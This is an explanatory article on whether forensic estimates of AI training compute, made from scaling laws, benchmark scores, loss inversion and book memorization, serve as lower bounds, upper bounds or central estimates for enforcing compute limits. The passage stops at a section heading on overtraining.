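# Whether forensic estimates of AI training compute are lower bounds, upper bounds or neither

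## What is a forensic estimate of training compute, and what would make it a bound?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. A forensic estimate of training compute is worked out afterwards from the finished model, using its weights or its performance, without relying on the developer's records. Some laws set thresholds for training compute, as do some of the eight proposed international agreements that *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) surveys. A government that checks such a threshold cannot simply take the developer's word. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) models the developer as a "covert adversary", one that breaks the rule only if it can still appear compliant, so an estimate that comes from the model itself would be useful.

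A forensic estimate of training compute can be too high or too low. Whether it can still serve as a lower or upper bound depends on how the estimate is made and exactly what it is meant to measure.

### Parameters, tokens and FLOP

A language model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, arranged in a structure called the architecture. It learns from text cut into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) performed in training, each a single arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) distinguishes this total from FLOP/s, which measures a chip's speed. An Nvidia A100 chip running at its full speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s for a week performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

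For most language models a short rule gives the total. Processing one token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so 2 FLOP. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, costs about twice as much again, and that brings the sum to 6. With N parameters and D training tokens:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models, prefers this kind of count to one based on hardware when a developer has published enough detail for it but no compute total. In a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, N includes only the active ones.

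The result depends on which stages of training are counted in D. The technical report *Limite 1B* (2026) presents its 6ND figure for a small model as an estimate, not a measured total. The figure includes pretraining, distillation and supervised fine-tuning but leaves out reinforcement learning. The figures for rival models in the same chart cover other combinations of stages.

Anyone who holds the weights can count the model's parameters, N. The number of training tokens, D, is much harder to recover, so a forensic estimate usually has to rely on the model's performance.

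### From loss back to compute

The basic measure of quality is loss, which expresses how badly a model predicts text; lower is better. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models of various sizes on various amounts of text and fitted a scaling law to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, since text is never wholly predictable. The second term is the added loss from having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the added loss from limited training. A, B, α and β are fitted constants.

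Because compute is about 6ND, the law also shows which mix of size and data reaches a given loss with the least compute. This compute-optimal mix is roughly 20 tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, with the same amount of compute as the earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on less than a quarter as much text. Chinchilla did better across a wide range of tests. Models trained with equal compute can therefore differ in ability, which makes it risky to infer either from the other.

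Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the original fitting procedure for the formula had stopped too early. They refitted it to data reconstructed from a published chart and obtained:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 billion parameters on 1.6 trillion tokens. By the rule of 6, this takes 7.7 × 10²² FLOP, and the refitted law predicts a loss of about 2.06. An inspector who can measure that loss but has not seen the weights can use the law to find the least compute that would reach it. That minimum is 4.8 × 10²² FLOP, for a model of about 20 billion parameters trained on 400 billion tokens. This is a reference estimate, meaning the compute that the reference models, whose training compute is known, would have needed to reach the same loss.

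In this case it is too low by a factor of 1.6. The developer used 200 tokens per parameter, ten times the compute-optimal ratio of 20. Training beyond that ratio is called overtraining. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the ratio minimises loss only for a fixed training budget, and that developers deliberately go far beyond it to get a small model that is cheap to run.

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, distorted the parameter counts behind the law's fit in four ways, and the main results, including the ratio of about 20, withstood sizeable distortions. The law is less reliable for extrapolation. In the tests in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026), it described the data well when fitted to all of it, but its predictions for larger runs got worse as the compute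 gap between the fitted and predicted runs grew. This matters for compute limits because they concern very large models, where an inspector may have few reference models of similar size.

### Three totals under one name

Training compute here means final-run compute, the FLOP used in the training that directly produced the finished weights. This includes post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into a useful assistant. Industry practice is close to this. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute recommends leaving out discarded versions and branches of a model, as well as operations repeated only to save memory.

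Lineage compute adds the compute of everything the model inherits from. A developer may start from already trained weights (warm-starting), use text that another model wrote, or train a student model on the outputs of a teacher model (distillation). For distillation, Epoch AI lists the compute used to train the student, train the teacher, and produce the teacher's outputs. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) defines training compute in this broad way, going back recursively through every AI output that fed into the model and stopping only where a human has significantly changed the input. Such a total can be counted in principle, but only if the necessary hardware is in place before training starts. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a scheme in which processors attach a receipt to each intermediate result, so that an auditor can add up the receipts all the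 way back to the random numbers from which training began.

Project compute is all the compute the developer used to produce the model, including experiments and failed runs. It can be far larger than the compute used in the final run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put the share of final runs at 9.6% for OpenAI and, among Chinese developers, 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax. These are shares of spending. The share in FLOP is probably somewhat higher, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do.

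Whether an estimate is too high or too low can depend on which compute is counted. Suppose a company distils a model from a competitor's. Its final run takes 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and its experiments and abandoned runs take another 1.8 × 10²⁵. The competitor used 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train the teacher and 1 × 10²⁴ to produce the outputs for the student. An analyst estimates 10²⁵ FLOP from the student's abilities.

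| Meaning of "training compute" | True total (FLOP) | The estimate of 10²⁵ is |
|---|---|---|
| Final-run compute | 2 × 10²⁴ | 5 times too high |
| Project compute | 2 × 10²⁵ | half the true total |
| Lineage compute | 5.3 × 10²⁵ | about a fifth of the true total |

The analyst's figure is above one total and below the other two. Lineage compute also exceeds project compute here, because the teacher's computation took place at another company. The figure can sensibly be called a lower or an upper bound only once it is clear which total it is meant to bound.

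### Strict bounds, statistical bounds and central estimates

A lower bound is a figure at or below the true value, and an upper bound is one at or above it. A regulator can establish a violation if a lower bound is above the legal limit, and rule one out if an upper bound is below the limit.

A strict bound cannot fail so long as its premises hold. Chip capacity gives a strict upper bound, because a thousand A100s at the speed given above cannot perform more than 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP in a week. Actual runs perform well under this, since large training runs typically reach 30–50% of peak speed, according to Epoch AI. This calculation requires a chip count, and the finished model alone gives neither a strict upper bound nor a useful strict lower bound. There is no strict upper bound because a developer can always use extra compute that doesn't affect the model's abilities. There is no useful strict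 lower bound because, as Shavit notes, people can copy weights undetectably, so a developer can take someone else's model and train it a little further, using very little compute in the final run.

A statistical bound, which fails in at most a stated share of cases, is still possible. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) fits a curve that can serve as one, although its purpose is to predict scores from compute. The paper uses test scores for thousands of models, along with the pretraining compute of the base model behind each, to estimate the score that 98% of models at a given compute do not exceed. On MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge, that score is 56.3% at 10²⁴ FLOP. If a model of unknown compute scores 56.3%, the curve therefore gives a lower bound of 10²⁴ FLOP on its base model's pretraining compute. Such bounds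 should fail for about one model in fifty.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the curve holds for newer models by fitting it to models from one period and checking it against models from the next. The share of newer models under the curve missed its target by about 2.2 percentage points on average, so a nominal failure rate of 2% could be 4% in practice. Four of the six tests gave stable results over time. On a test of hard mathematics problems, newer models beat the curve more often than the target allowed, particularly in the earliest comparison, so a lower bound on compute based on that test would have failed too often.

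A failure rate measured on a sample of ordinary developers' models may not hold for treaty enforcement, because a developer trying to evade a limit will choose its methods with the test in mind.

A central estimate is neither a lower nor an upper bound, because the true value is about as likely to lie above it as below. Published compute figures are often central estimates, and the better ones include a range. Epoch AI grades its entries as "Confident", "Likely" or "Speculative", with 90% intervals that extend by a factor of 3, 10 or 31 respectively in each direction. A speculative estimate of 10²⁵ FLOP therefore has an interval from about 3 × 10²³ to 3 × 10²⁶. The ends of that interval are statistical bounds, but the middle figure would be wrong as a lower bound about half the time.

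### A formula for keeping the errors apart

The 8-billion-parameter model came out too low and the distilled model too high, for unrelated reasons. One line of bookkeeping covers both:

final-run compute = reference estimate × W / (A × R)

W is the factor by which waste and overtraining increase compute. A (unrelated to the constant A in the scaling law) is the factor by which the developer's methods reduce the compute needed, compared with the methods behind the reference models. R is the factor by which inheriting from another model reduces the compute needed for the final run. The reference estimate is too low when W is greater than A × R and too high when W is smaller.

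For the overtrained model, W is 1.6 and both A and R are 1. For the distilled model, one set of values that fits is W = 2, A = 4 and R = 2.5, which turns the analyst's 10²⁵ into the true 2 × 10²⁴. If W had been 10, the three factors would have happened to cancel and the estimate would have been exactly right.

A recent statement from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, points towards a large A. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese news report, quotes co-founder Sam McCandlish as stating on 4 December 2026 that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute behind Claude, and that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP. McCandlish credited much of the recent gain in ability to better algorithms, and Anthropic believes that it trains more efficiently than its peers. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports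 that the figure includes post-training, so it is at least close to final-run compute, but it does not separate A from R.

The formula also shows what would turn a reference estimate into a bound. If A × R stays below 10 in 95% of cases, and W never drops below 1, then a tenth of the reference estimate is a lower bound that fails at most 5% of the time. An upper bound needs a cap on W and some assurance that A × R does not drop below 1. Neither W nor A × R is guaranteed to stay at 1 or above. A is below 1 for a developer whose methods are worse than those behind the reference models, and W can be below 1 if the reference models were heavily overtrained.

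The equation is true by definition, so no experiment could refute it, and none of this is an established law. Examining a finished model does not give the three values separately. The factors also overlap. Training text written by another model counts as inheritance (R), but a developer might equally describe it as a better data recipe (A), so an analyst has to take care not to count it twice. A student model that learns from a teacher may need a different amount of text than a model that learns alone, which would change what counts as overtraining.

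R measures only how much inheritance reduced the final run's compute, which can differ greatly from the compute used to produce what was inherited. The hypothetical student would have needed 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP without its teacher, but training the teacher took ten times that. Setting R to 1 therefore does not give lineage compute. No setting of the factors gives project compute, because W covers only compute used inefficiently within the final run and excludes abandoned runs.

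## How is training compute inferred from a finished model?

How an analyst makes a reference estimate depends on their access to the model. An analyst who can only ask the model questions can use its test scores. One who has the weights can also count the parameters, measure the loss and try to work out how many tokens the developer used. A newer technique requires only question access and estimates the parameter count from how well the model remembers famous books.

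### Reading compute off benchmark scores

When a developer has disclosed little about a model's architecture, data or hardware, Epoch AI may estimate the model's training compute from its scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. A score is usually the share of questions the model answers correctly. Epoch AI describes the procedure in *Estimation*, the documentation for its model database.

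The analyst first collects models of known training compute, such as Llama 3 and Nemotron 4, along with their scores on many benchmarks. For each benchmark the analyst then fits a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at low scores, climbs through the middle and flattens again near the top. If x is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, a simple version is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − m)))

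where m is the value of x at which models score 50% and k sets how steeply the curve climbs. To estimate the compute of an unknown model, the analyst runs the curve backwards:

x = m + (1/k) × ln(score / (1 − score))

On a hypothetical benchmark with m = 24 and k = 2, a model's score of 73% gives x ≈ 24.5, or about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Epoch AI recommends combining many benchmarks to estimate compute, because a model may be unusually good at one kind of question. The choice of curve comes from Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance*, which found aggregate scores on two broad test collections, BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU, fairly predictable. That study used simple curves because it had only tens of data points per task. It converted each model's loss into the compute that an optimally trained model would have needed to reach it, which removes the effect of overtraining.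 The estimation procedure uses the compute that developers actually spent, so its scatter is probably wider.

The analyst then cross-validates the estimates by holding back some of the scores, fitting the curves again and checking that the estimates are still reasonable. This catches estimates that depend on a few odd results. It can't show that an estimate is right, since nobody knows the model's true compute. A harder test would be to hide the compute of a reference model, estimate it from the other reference models and measure the error.

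Finally, the analyst may limit the fit to reference models about as efficient as the unknown one. For the leading language models of 2024, Epoch AI used only models whose algorithmic efficiency was similar to Llama 3's or better. This choice can affect the estimate more than how the curve is fitted. If less efficient models needed three times the compute to reach the same scores, a curve fitted to them gives an estimate three times as high. But the restriction leaves fewer data points, and the analyst has to guess how efficient the unknown model is before estimating its compute. The guess also becomes outdated as methods improve.

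Scores near the top of a benchmark carry little information about compute. On the invented benchmark above, a rise from 50% to 52% raises the estimate by about 10%, while a rise from 97% to 99% multiplies it by 3.6. A two-point difference can easily come from luck or from a few questions with faulty answer keys. Harder benchmarks help, but old and new models may then have no tests in common. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) addresses this by jointly fitting a capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark. A model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability, so models that took different tests can be placed on one scale, which an analyst could plot against compute.

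Training for step-by-step reasoning also complicates these estimates, because it raises scores far more per FLOP than pretraining does. Epoch AI estimates that the reasoning training of OpenAI's o1 (in its "high" setting) probably used less than 10% of the compute that went into pretraining GPT-4o. Someone using a curve fitted only to models without such training would wrongly infer a large amount of extra compute from the jump in scores.

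### Curves through the middle and curves along the edge

An ordinary fit of score against compute runs through the middle of the reference models, with some scoring above the curve for their compute and others below it. When an analyst uses the curve to infer compute from a score, the estimate is too high for models above the curve and too low for models below it. The fitting procedure roughly balances these errors, so the result is a central estimate, and without further evidence the analyst can't tell whether it is too high or too low for a particular model.

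The errors can still lean in one direction for a particular developer. A company with unusually efficient methods will tend to have all its models above the curve, so estimates of their compute will tend to be too high. Anthropic's statement that outsiders had generally overestimated its compute fits this pattern. However, Vladimir Nesov, in a reply to backslashN, pointed out that the largest Claude models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Averaging the estimates for a company's models would not remove an error they all share.

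For a lower bound, the analyst has to fit the top edge of the data instead, which marks the best scores that developers have reached with a given amount of compute. The same edge shows the least compute with which they have reached a given score. Zhang and colleagues fit their 98% curve by assigning a penalty of 0.98 per unit of distance to each model above the curve and 0.02 per unit to each model below it. Because the penalty per unit is 49 times as large for models above the curve, the fit pushes the curve up until only about 2% of models remain there.

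The failure rate is the same when the curve is used in reverse, to infer compute from a score. Whatever a model's true compute is, the bound fails only if the model is among the 2% that beat the curve at that compute. Zhang and colleagues avoid drawing the curve through the very highest scores, which would seem safer still, because outliers turn up in every model family. A single model that had seen the test questions in training could lower the whole bound.

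An edge curve gives a less precise estimate than the central curve. Suppose the reference models scatter around the central curve by a factor of 3 in compute (one standard deviation, assuming a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale). The 98% edge then lies about a factor of 10 away, so a central estimate of 10²⁵ FLOP becomes a lower bound of roughly 10²⁴. A regulator relying on that lower bound would not enforce a legal limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, even though the model has about a 50% chance of exceeding it.

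The curve also marks the boundary only for the models in the sample. Zhang and colleagues note that if an under-represented family of models consistently does better at the same compute, the true boundary lies above their curve. They tested the curve on newer models only within the range of compute that both periods covered, so the 2% is an extrapolation for a model larger than every reference model.

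Setting an upper bound on compute would require knowing the lowest scores that developers get with a given amount of compute. These scores rise much less steadily with compute than the highest scores do. Among models without post-training, Zhang and colleagues often found that a model with more compute scored lower than one with less, whereas the highest scores of post-trained models rose far more consistently. There is also no minimum score for a given amount of compute, since a developer can always waste it.

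Epoch AI's error bands are also two-sided. They extend a factor of 3, 10 or 31 above and below the central estimate, depending on its confidence grade. If the 10% of true values that fall outside a band are split evenly, 5% lie beyond each end. To show with 95% confidence that a model exceeded a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, a regulator would then need a central estimate of 3 × 10²⁵, 10²⁶ or 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the three grades respectively.

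Epoch AI grades each estimate by which inputs are uncertain and by how much. A figure counts as "Confident" if the developer reported it or if it follows from reported details with little guesswork. The entry for MedBERT, a medical language model, is only "Likely" because the developers reported using one chip for a week but not the number format, which could change the estimate fourfold. GPT-4 is "Speculative" because its estimate relies on second-hand reports. Epoch AI set the bands by informed judgement rather than by counting how often past estimates missed. Benchmark-based estimates will seldom qualify for the narrowest band.

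### Counting parameters and solving for tokens

An inspector with the weights can count N exactly and measure the loss, L. In the scaling law L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, that leaves the number of training tokens, D, as the only unknown. Rearranging gives

D = (B / (L − E − A/N^α))^(1/β)

and multiplying 6 × N × D then gives the compute. On paper this beats an estimate from loss alone. Since the inspector knows how small the model is, overtraining should show up as a large D instead of disappearing.

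Consider a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. Its true compute is 6 × 8 × 10⁹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. With the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues refitted, the law gives

L = 1.8172 + 0.1733 + 0.0316 ≈ 2.022

If the inspector measures exactly this loss, the inversion returns the right answer. Small errors in the measurement change it a great deal:

| Measured loss | Inferred tokens | Inferred compute (FLOP) |
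|---|---|---|
| 2.032 | 7 trillion | 3.4 × 10²³ |
| 2.022 (correct) | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ |
| 2.012 | 42 trillion | 2.0 × 10²⁴ |
| 1.990 or lower | no solution | none |

An error of 0.01 is half a percent of the loss, but the compute inferred at the two ends of that error range differs by a factor of 6.

After the inspector subtracts E and the parameter term, only 0.0316 remains from which to infer the amount of data, so an error of 0.01 is nearly a third of the remainder. The exponent 1/β, which is about 2.7, then magnifies the error, so each 1% error in the remainder becomes an error of about 2.7% in the number of tokens.

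Further text hardly improves an overtrained model. Increasing the training data more than ninefold, from 1.6 trillion to 15 trillion tokens, lowers the predicted loss of the 8-billion-parameter model by only 0.04. If the developer had stopped at the compute-optimal 160 billion tokens, the remainder would have been 0.166, and the same error of 0.01 would have put the inferred data between 136 and 190 billion tokens. Inferring data from loss therefore works tolerably for models trained near the optimum but poorly for small, heavily trained models, where an inspector needs it most.

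The errors are also lopsided. Measuring the loss 0.01 too high roughly halves the inferred data, while measuring it 0.01 too low nearly triples it. At 1.990 the remainder is zero and the formula gives an infinite dataset. Better training methods have the same effect as measuring the loss too low. If the developer's methods lowered the loss by 0.03 compared with the models behind the law, the inferred dataset would grow to tens of quadrillions of tokens. An inspector would notice that something was wrong with that figure, but an improvement of 0.01 would produce a believable one that is almost three times too high.

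So far the constants have been treated as exact, and they are not. Besiroglu and colleagues give a standard error of 0.03 for E, about as large as the whole remainder, and 1,293 for B, which they estimate at 2,085. Errors in fitted constants partly cancel one another, so varying one at a time would exaggerate the problem. It is fairer to compare complete fits:

- The original constants of Hoffmann and colleagues, before rounding, turn the same loss of 2.022 into 1.1 trillion tokens. The inferred compute is then 5.5 × 10²², about a thirteenth of the true figure.
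- Besiroglu and colleagues left out five unusual training runs from their main fit. When they put the five back, the constants change enough that no model with 8 billion parameters could get below a loss of about 2.07. A loss of 2.022 then has no solution.

All three fits rest on the same set of experiments. Besiroglu and colleagues had to read the losses from the colours of a published chart, which limited their accuracy to about 0.01, and an error of that size greatly changes the estimates in the table. The experiments used between 5 and 500 billion tokens. A dataset of 15 trillion tokens is thirty times the largest of these, so the inversion relies on extrapolating the curve far beyond the range where anyone fitted it.

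A better formula may help. *Skaling* (2026) compares the Chinchilla form with a newer law on the same collections of training runs. On one collection, the Chinchilla form's error was about 2.6 times as large when extrapolating to more data as within the fitted range. The newer law cut the error on larger datasets by more than half. But predicting loss more accurately does not remove the instability, because loss changes very little once a model has seen a great deal of text.

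### Why losses on different text do not compare

Inverting the scaling law also assumes that the inspector's measured loss is comparable to the losses used to fit the law. Loss depends on the text it is measured on, since some text is easier to predict. In *PALOMA*, Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) objected to reporting loss on a single body of text and assuming that it carries over to others. They built a benchmark that measures loss on many kinds of text separately.

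Recent disclosures by two leading developers show how widely loss scales can differ. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed that AI developers use pretraining loss as a shared yardstick, and published OpenAI's own measurements for 13 models. Cotra and Denain (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the test text comes from OpenAI's own codebase. Pachocki expects transformative new abilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.7, according to a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). In the refitted Chinchilla law, even an ideal predictor has a loss of 1.8172, so an inspector could not use that law to estimate compute from a loss of 0.7. Without OpenAI's test text, an inspector also could not place another company's model on OpenAI's scale.

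Kaplan (2026) responded with Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Kaplan cautioned against comparing anything but the shapes of the two companies' curves, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units.

Developers usually state loss per token, but they cut text into tokens in different ways, so their units differ. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which makes its loss per token look lower. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 2,600. If one model's tokenizer cuts the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other's cuts it into 1,600, their losses per token are 2.0 and about 1.6. For the 8-billion-parameter model, half a percent more tokens would lower the loss per token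 by 0.01.

Differences in tokenization can be corrected for. Taylor and McCoy propose a measure that does this in *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*, and dividing the total loss by the number of characters would do much the same. The inspector would then also have to express the scaling law in the new unit. If enough reference models of a suitable size exist, the cleanest method is to run them and the suspect model on the same text and fit a new scaling law to the results.

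Kaplan stresses that pretraining loss describes the raw model before reinforcement learning, which is part of post-training. An inspector often has only the finished model, whose predictions post-training has changed. Even a perfect inversion would recover only the number of pretraining tokens, so the total would omit post-training compute.

Loss and benchmark scores can point to very different amounts of compute for the same model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads OpenAI's figures as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, and attributes most of the progress between them to post-training and reasoning. Compute estimates based on loss would then be similar for the two models, while estimates from a curve fitted to benchmark scores would be far higher for GPT-5.2. Mowshowitz also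 says that OpenAI's series may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which would make that comparison less certain. Still, a wide gap between the two kinds of estimate suggests that some of a model's ability came from something other than pretraining compute.

### Bounds on size from memorised books

An outsider doesn't even know a closed model's parameter count. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) estimates a minimum for it from the model's answers alone. The method relies on nearly every developer training on texts such as *Hamlet*, the Bible and *Alice in Wonderland*, and on larger models memorizing more of them word for word.

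Nikolić took fragments of six lengths, from 4 to 24 words, from 37 such texts and asked each model for the next word. Each text supplied 100 fragments of each length. Nikolić phrased each request in five ways and counted the answer as correct if any of them produced the right word. Four recent and obscure texts served as a baseline for how well a model guesses words it has not memorised. Each model needed 123,000 queries, which yielded 444 accuracy figures with and without the baseline subtracted.

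Two methods estimate a model's size from these figures. One condenses them into a single index that captures as much of the variation between models as possible, then fits a curve of parameter count against that index. The other compares models in pairs and tests whether one predicts the books better so consistently that chance is an unlikely explanation.

Nikolić calibrated both on 19 models of known size, from 8 to 405 billion parameters. All were dense models, which use every parameter for every token. The curve explained 95% of the variation in the logarithm of size. Nikolić then left out each model in turn and estimated its size from the other 18. Every estimate was within a factor of 2 of the true size. When the pairwise test rated one model as larger, it was correct about 91% of the time.

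To get a lower bound for a new model, Nikolić halves the figure from the curve. The pairwise test supplies a second bound, the size of the largest dense model that the new model beats. The final bound is the higher of the two. Nikolić tried this on 16 mixture-of-experts models of known size, and none of the bounds exceeded the true total. They ranged from 11% to 86% of it. Five of the sixteen, in billions of parameters:

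| Model | True total | Estimate from the curve | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| WizardLM-2 8x22B | 176 | 302 | 151 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 670 | 434 | 405 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1,000 | 667 | 405 |
| MiMo-V2-Pro | 1,000 | 198 | 111 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B-A3B | 80 | 51 | 35 |

Sixteen successes are encouraging, but a method that fails 17% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of showing no failures in sixteen independent trials. Nikolić argues that the curve should never overshoot the total size of a mixture-of-experts model, because such a model uses only part of its parameters at a time. For WizardLM it overshot by 70%, and the bound held only because of the halving. Choosing the higher of two bounds also adds some risk, since the result is too high if either bound is.

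Nikolić then applied the method to 21 closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba. The lower bounds ranged from 2 billion parameters for GPT-5.4 nano to 433 billion for Claude Opus 4.6, with 111 billion for GPT-5.4 and 405 billion for Gemini 3 Flash. Within each generation, the bounds followed the order of the companies' product lines, although the method did not use that order as an input. The pairwise test could not produce a bound above 405 billion because no larger dense model was available for comparison. For Alibaba's three models, the lower bound was slightly higher than the curve's central estimate (104 billion against 96 billion for the largest), so the lower bound is not always the more conservative figure.

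Since the true sizes are secret, the closest thing to a check is to compare the results of different methods. Li's "incompressible knowledge probes" estimate a model's size from 1,400 factual questions. According to Nikolić, they put OpenAI's GPT Mini at 137 billion parameters, while Nikolić's own lower bound for it is 12 billion. Both figures could be right, because a lower bound can be far below the true value. But Nikolić's central estimate for each of the two GPT mini models tested is 21 billion. Li's estimate is more than six times that, although both methods rely on what a model has memorized.

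Nikolić assumes that no developer is trying to fool the test. A company could lower the bound by making its model forget the books, which would leave the bound valid but useless for enforcement. A false accusation would come from a model that remembers more than its size suggests. Hidden reasoning before each answer could produce this extra recall, so Nikolić tested only models that can answer without it. Much longer training might also produce it, since the method assumes that size outweighs training duration and everything else that affects memory.

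### From a minimum size to a minimum compute

Even a reliable minimum for a model's size would not give a minimum for its developer's training compute, because the developer may not have trained all those parameters. For example, one of the 405-billion-parameter models in Nikolić's calibration set is Hermes 3, which Nous Research built on Meta's Llama 3.1. Its size reflects Meta's training run far more than Nous Research's own.

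In a mixture-of-experts model, compute depends on the active parameters, while Nikolić's bound applies to the total. Qwen3-Next has 80 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token (the "A3B" in its name). Nikolić's lower bound of 35 billion is correct for the total, but an analyst who used it as N in the 6 × N × D rule would overstate the compute nearly twelvefold.

The analyst also still needs the number of training tokens. A dense model with 400 billion parameters takes 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train at 20 tokens per parameter and a tenth of that at 2 tokens per parameter. A measured loss narrows the range, because a model trained on too little text would predict badly. For the loss of 2.06 in the earlier example, the minimum was 4.8 × 10²² FLOP, with a model of about 20 billion parameters. If the analyst also knows that the model is dense and has at least 100 billion parameters,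 the minimum rises to 8.6 × 10²² FLOP. The size bound helps here because 100 billion is more than the compute-optimal size for that loss. An overtrained model is smaller than the optimal size, so a lower bound on its size does not raise the minimum.

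## How much compute can waste and overtraining hide?

One reason to treat a forensic estimate as a lower bound is that a developer can use compute that leaves little or no trace in the finished model. An investigator who works backwards from the model misses that compute and so estimates too low. How reliable the bound is depends on how much compute developers actually use this way, and on whether they use it in the final run or elsewhere in the project.

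### Why weights cannot cap the compute

Suppose a developer finishes a model, saves the weights and trains a copy for another year. The copy turns out no better, so the developer deletes it and releases the saved weights, which are identical to what they would have been without the extra year.

The compute from that year counts only as project compute, because it did not produce the released weights. But a developer can also waste compute inside the final run. It could calculate every training step ten times, perhaps to catch faulty chips, and apply the result once. The run would use ten times as many FLOP and produce the same weights.

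*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a related problem in proving which data produced a model. A developer can easily fake a training record by declaring that the run began from the final weights, which would imply that training took no compute. A developer can also invent training examples that push the weights in whatever direction the false record requires. The paper's scheme therefore makes the developer commit in advance to a random starting point and an order for the data. Without such commitments, the same weights are consistent with training histories of very different lengths.

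This rules out a strict upper bound, but it doesn't show that large amounts of pure waste are common. Wasting 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about $12 million to $56 million if, as Denain and Wu assume, chips cost $1.50 to $3 per hour and run at 15–35% of peak speed in pretraining. A developer who breaks a compute limit to get a better model also gains nothing from operations that leave the model unchanged. The hidden compute that matters most in practice is therefore compute that developers have a reason to buy.

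### Overtraining a small model

The model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens took 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, and the refitted Chinchilla law gives it a loss of about 2.022. It closely resembles Meta's Llama 3 8B, which *Agentic Large Language Models* puts at roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter. To estimate how much of the model's compute is hidden, an investigator needs to know the least compute that could reach the same loss.

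Schaeffer and colleagues set out the derivation. For a fixed budget C, the number of tokens D is C/(6N), so the loss depends on the parameter count N alone. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best N, at which

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

Because α and β are almost equal (0.348 and 0.366), limited size and limited data add about the same amount to the loss of a model that reaches that loss with the least compute. In the 8-billion-parameter model, limited size adds 0.173 and limited data adds only 0.032. A developer could reach the same loss with about 34 billion parameters and 0.64 trillion tokens, using 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP. An investigator who assumes compute-optimal training would therefore underestimate the 8-billion-parameter model's training compute by a factor of about 5.5.

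The gap widens as the developer adds data to the same 8-billion-parameter model:

| Training tokens | True compute (FLOP) | Least compute for the same loss (FLOP) | Estimate too low by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 billion | 7.7 × 10²¹ | 7.7 × 10²¹ | 1 |
| 1.6 trillion | 7.7 × 10²² | 4.8 × 10²² | 1.6 |
| 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | 1.3 × 10²³ | 5.5 |
| 150 trillion | 7.2 × 10²⁴ | 2.2 × 10²³ | 33 |
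| Unlimited | Unlimited | 3.3 × 10²³ | Unlimited |

Even with unlimited data, the loss of an 8-billion-parameter model only falls to about 1.990, because the model is small. A compute-optimal model reaches that loss with 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP, so under this law the reference estimate cannot exceed that figure, however long the developer trains the 8-billion-parameter model. The lower rows extrapolate far beyond the experiments behind the law, so the exact factors are uncertain.

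Knowing the parameter count lets an investigator recover part of the hidden compute. If the investigator measures the loss 0.01 too high, the estimate is about half the true compute when the parameter count is known and about a seventh when it isn't.

Using the parameter count makes the estimate more accurate on average but less reliable as a lower bound. If the measured loss is 0.01 too low, solving for tokens gives nearly three times the true compute, while the estimate that assumes compute-optimal training rises only to 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP, which is still well below the true figure.

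An investigator who knows the parameter count but has no usable loss can make a larger error. Assuming 20 tokens per parameter gives 7.7 × 10²¹ FLOP for this model, which is too low by a factor of 94.

### Why developers overtrain, and by how much

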